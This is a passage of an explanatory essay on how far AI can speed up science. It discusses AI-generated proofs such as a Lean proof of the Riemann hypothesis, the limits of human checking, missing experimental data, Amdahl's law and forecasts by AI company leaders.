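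The server has volunteer moderators and cannot check papers in depth. It therefore relies on outside peer review for survey articles and position papers, according to The Decoder. This moves the work to journal referees, most of whom are also unpaid.

### What happened to AI-made proofs

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so it is a good place to study human checking. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) divides the work on a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and working it into the field's standard theory. Tao expects AI-made proofs to pile up between these stages, and considers the last stage the slowest and most valuable.

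AI has already made the first two stages much faster. In a controlled test that Tao describes, experts gave four AI systems ten unpublished research problems. At least one system produced an acceptable solution to seven of them, at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

Proofs can now be verified quickly because AI can translate them into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to translate OpenAI's 166-page paper on the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. The estimate is rough, since Cook assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much work as a page of an undergraduate textbook, but the gap would be huge even if the estimate were far off. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude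 produced a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had been working together on such a proof since 2024.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years. Alpöge found the proof with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, without a readable paper. The next day, the two organizations behind Lean and its main library of mathematics declared full confidence in it. According to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), Alpöge first said a written version would be over 250,000 pages long, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was 60,000.

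The mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof must be intelligible and give people insight. By that definition, a proof that only a computer has read does not count.

AI proofs may be hard to understand for reasons other than length. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares AI and human proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by which earlier results each proof uses. Proofs from different AI runs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to the human proofs. This gap was more likely to appear for propositions with more complex proofs. Euclid's geometry is elementary, so this is only a hint about research mathematics, but it suggests AI proofs could become less familiar as theorems get harder.

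The response to the Riemann announcement is the best evidence against a long delay. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists what people working with AI did in the following days. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic shortened the proof to about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed AI models in writing a 265-page explanation, and Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account that lists the steps it still assumes without proof. The company Axiom extended the method to a related family of problems within ten days, though its result still depends on three published theorems.

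AI also helped people find mistakes. Another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, released a 940-page claimed proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument depended on one step equivalent to the hypothesis.

A written explanation doesn't guarantee human understanding, though, especially when AI wrote it. Tao observes that AI-written mathematics often dwells on trivial steps and hurries past the new ones. It can also be too smooth, because a human author's awkward passages often show readers where the difficulty lies. Mathematicians want to understand the proof, and on December 1 hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

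The most famous problem in mathematics easily attracts experts' attention. OpenAI released 377 results on October 6, and within two weeks experts had worked through one of them, a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). They found that the proof connected well-known ideas in a surprising way and needed no new concepts. Quanta contrasts it with other recent AI proofs, which experts had not worked through. People can evidently absorb an important AI-made proof quickly, but absorbing hundreds at once is harder.

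Experimental science also has nothing like Lean. No program can confirm that a detector's calibration is right or that an analysis has included every important source of error. When AI agents measured the Higgs signal in CMS data, for example, several reviewing agents and a physicist approved an analysis that had left out the best background estimate.

### Information that nobody has collected

Sometimes neither more tests of a known kind nor more careful review would be enough, because the existing data fit several explanations equally well. Suppose A and B are two explanations for the same data. According to Bayes' rule,

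odds of A over B after the data = odds before × (probability of the data if A is true / probability of the data if B is true).

If explanations A and B predict the data equally well, the ratio in brackets is 1 and the odds don't change. A more intelligent analyst could find an argument that changes the odds assigned before seeing the data, for example that A is much simpler. But only an observation that A and B predict differently can change the ratio.

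All three fields lack the data to answer some of their questions. Astronomers have many light curves of type Ia supernovae but not the follow-up spectra that would show which star systems produce them. For most genetic variants in the ClinVar database, only one laboratory has submitted a classification, so researchers have few other patients to compare. Particle physicists cannot tell from stored LHC data whether the triggers deleted events containing a new particle.

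Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the old Earth-centered model predicted the planets' positions about as well as the Sun-centered one, because astronomers kept adding small circles to the orbits to make it fit. In their account, the Sun-centered model won because it was simpler, and better prediction alone would never have led to it. But new observations mattered too. In 1610, Galileo saw through a telescope that Venus has a full set of phases like the Moon's, which was impossible under the old model. A model in which the planets circled the Sun and the Sun circled the Earth still fit, and astronomers did not rule it out directly until more than a century later, when they measured tiny shifts in the positions of stars.

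Missing information can also keep scientists from asking good questions. Agrawal and colleagues describe research that starts from an observation that contradicts accepted theory. They contrast data-rich biology with "anomaly-sparse physics", and the LHC's null results fit the latter description. Economists have developed a method in which a neural network searches for cases that an existing theory gets wrong. Something similar might work in physics, but it could only find anomalies that the data contain.

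Other information takes years to appear. If a treatment is supposed to prevent a disease over ten years, researchers have to wait ten years to see whether it does. They can shorten the wait if they find an early sign that reliably predicts the outcome, but they first need patients with known outcomes to show that the sign is reliable.

The difficulty with this position is that nobody can easily tell when existing data have been exhausted, so scientists may blame a lack of data when they have overlooked something in what they already have. ALEPH stopped taking data in 2000, but AI agents later used its records to make a kind of jet map that nobody had published for such collisions. Galaxy Zoo's volunteers noticed the green peas in existing SDSS images and investigated them with spectra that were already public. Co-Scientist reached Penadés's hypothesis without seeing the unpublished experiments.

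If several very different methods applied to the same data all fail to rule out the same explanations, another analysis is unlikely to help. Cheap AI agents make this test much easier to run, so they could show scientists sooner which questions need new instruments, even if the agents cannot answer those questions.

### No lasting stall

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes the most ambitious prediction. In a passage of the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* quoted by Agrawal and colleagues, he predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Amodei argues that a sufficiently capable AI would go beyond analyzing data to choose better experiments, replace some of them with simulations and invent new instruments, so the physical limits would loosen over time. In 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind similarly said that designing a drug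 might take months or even weeks instead of an average of ten years.

By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if the stages that AI cannot accelerate take up at most 10% of the original time. If laboratory work and clinical trials now take half of the time, AI would have to make them five times as fast even if everything else took no time at all. The prediction therefore depends on faster experiments as well as faster thinking.

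There is evidence that choosing better can save physical work. In Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on AI research tasks. Truong's team expects to get 2.6 times as many suitable supernovae from DESI by observing the same areas in a different order. Neither figure is close to ten, but gains multiply if they affect different parts of the work, so three independent gains of 2.2 would be enough to reach ten.

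New instruments have also removed bottlenecks that seemed permanent. Wire chambers ended the need to automate film scanning. Cheap sequencing had produced the large number of uncertain variants, but it also let researchers test thousands of variants together. Even in the Jones and Tonetti model, automation leads to more ideas and the ideas lead to more automation, so growth accelerates in both of their scenarios.

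In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman points to the "productivity paradox". Businesses bought large numbers of computers in the 1970s and 1980s, but economists saw little effect on productivity for years, partly because companies had to reorganize before they could make good use of the machines. Laboratories may also need to reorganize before they benefit much from AI. Agrawal and colleagues also recommend discounting the executives' predictions somewhat, since optimism helps them raise money.

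The length of the delay matters more than whether it eventually ends. Bubble-chamber groups worked on the film problem for about three decades before other detectors replaced the chambers. That is most of a physicist's career, even if the delay looks temporary in hindsight. Amodei's claim is more useful than a general promise that limits will loosen, because it specifies a time period and so can turn out to be wrong.

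### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the disagreement depends on how far predictions can replace tests. AI predicts best where it has many measured examples close to the new case, and Agrawal and colleagues expect human judgment to matter most where data are sparse. New discoveries often involve sparse data. Narayanan and Kapoor cite, for example, an AI model trained on 10 million planetary orbits that predicted orbits extremely well without learning the law of gravity.

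The consequences of a mistake matter as much as accuracy. A predictor that is right 92% of the time is excellent for deciding which molecules to test first, because the tests will catch its errors, but much less suitable for telling a patient that a variant is harmless. Official rules are worth watching. The next version of the rules for genetic variants, for example, may give computer predictions more weight. If regulators and medical bodies start accepting predictions where they now require measurements, physical testing will become less of a bottleneck.

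People also disagree about whether they have to understand a result for it to count. The answer depends on how they want to use the result. Mathematicians had already proved many theorems that hold if the Riemann hypothesis is true, and they can now rely on those theorems without following the 17 million lines. A weather forecast is useful even if nobody understands how the model made it, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some sciences aim mainly at such practical results.

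Understanding matters more when scientists want to build on a result. Tao argues that many applications become possible only after mathematicians have turned a proof into a clear general theory, and that AI learned from such theories. Understanding also helps where no independent check exists. Lean can verify a proof that nobody understands, but a physicist must understand how the detector and the event selection could have produced a strange peak to know whether it is real. Experimental scientists who gave up on understanding would lose one of their main ways to catch mistakes.

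Finally, the answers depend on how fast people can build laboratories and instruments, which varies greatly. Sequencing costs began to fall steeply as soon as large centers switched to new machines in 2008, but the LHC's current upgrade will take until about 2030, even though CERN had already designed it. AI may help design such a machine, but workers still have to build and install it. Small instruments that many laboratories can buy should therefore spread much faster than accelerators and large telescopes, even if AI makes design equally quick for all of them.

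### How good a guide the three fields are

This history covers particle physics, astronomy and genomics because their instruments produced more data than researchers could at first analyze. They are good examples of what happens when such a field gets better analysis, but they do not show how often a lack of analysis limits other sciences. A field that studies rare diseases, ancient manuscripts or large earthquakes may have little data for AI to analyze, and may gain less from the start.

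Duraisamy's estimates suggest that looking at pure mathematics instead of these three fields would have supported a more optimistic view of AI-driven science, and looking at commercial aviation a more pessimistic one.

Every process also has a slowest stage, so making analysis much faster will move the bottleneck in any field. Finding that it moved is less informative than measuring how much output rose before the next stage became the limit. In Alvarez's group, events measured per employee-hour rose fivefold between 1960 and 1966, a large gain even though people still had to scan the film.

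AI agents also do more kinds of work than the earlier tools. The Hough-Powell device measured tracks, a trigger selects events and Zoobot classifies galaxies. Each sped up one stage of research and left the rest to scientists. An agent can write the analysis software, propose an explanation, suggest an experiment to test it and draft the paper. The share of research that AI speeds up may therefore be much larger than for any earlier tool, which would raise Amdahl's ceiling.

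The size of the increase depends on whether the proposed explanations are right. In the test of Kosmos, outside scientists judged 58% of its interpretive statements accurate. Better models will probably raise that figure, but even at 95%, someone would have to find out which 5% were wrong. Earlier delays that came from a shortage of human thinking, such as the years between the FTO discovery and its explanation, are therefore a poor guide to how long AI would take. Delays from telescope time, growing cells or building accelerators are a better guide, because a faster reasoner would still face them.
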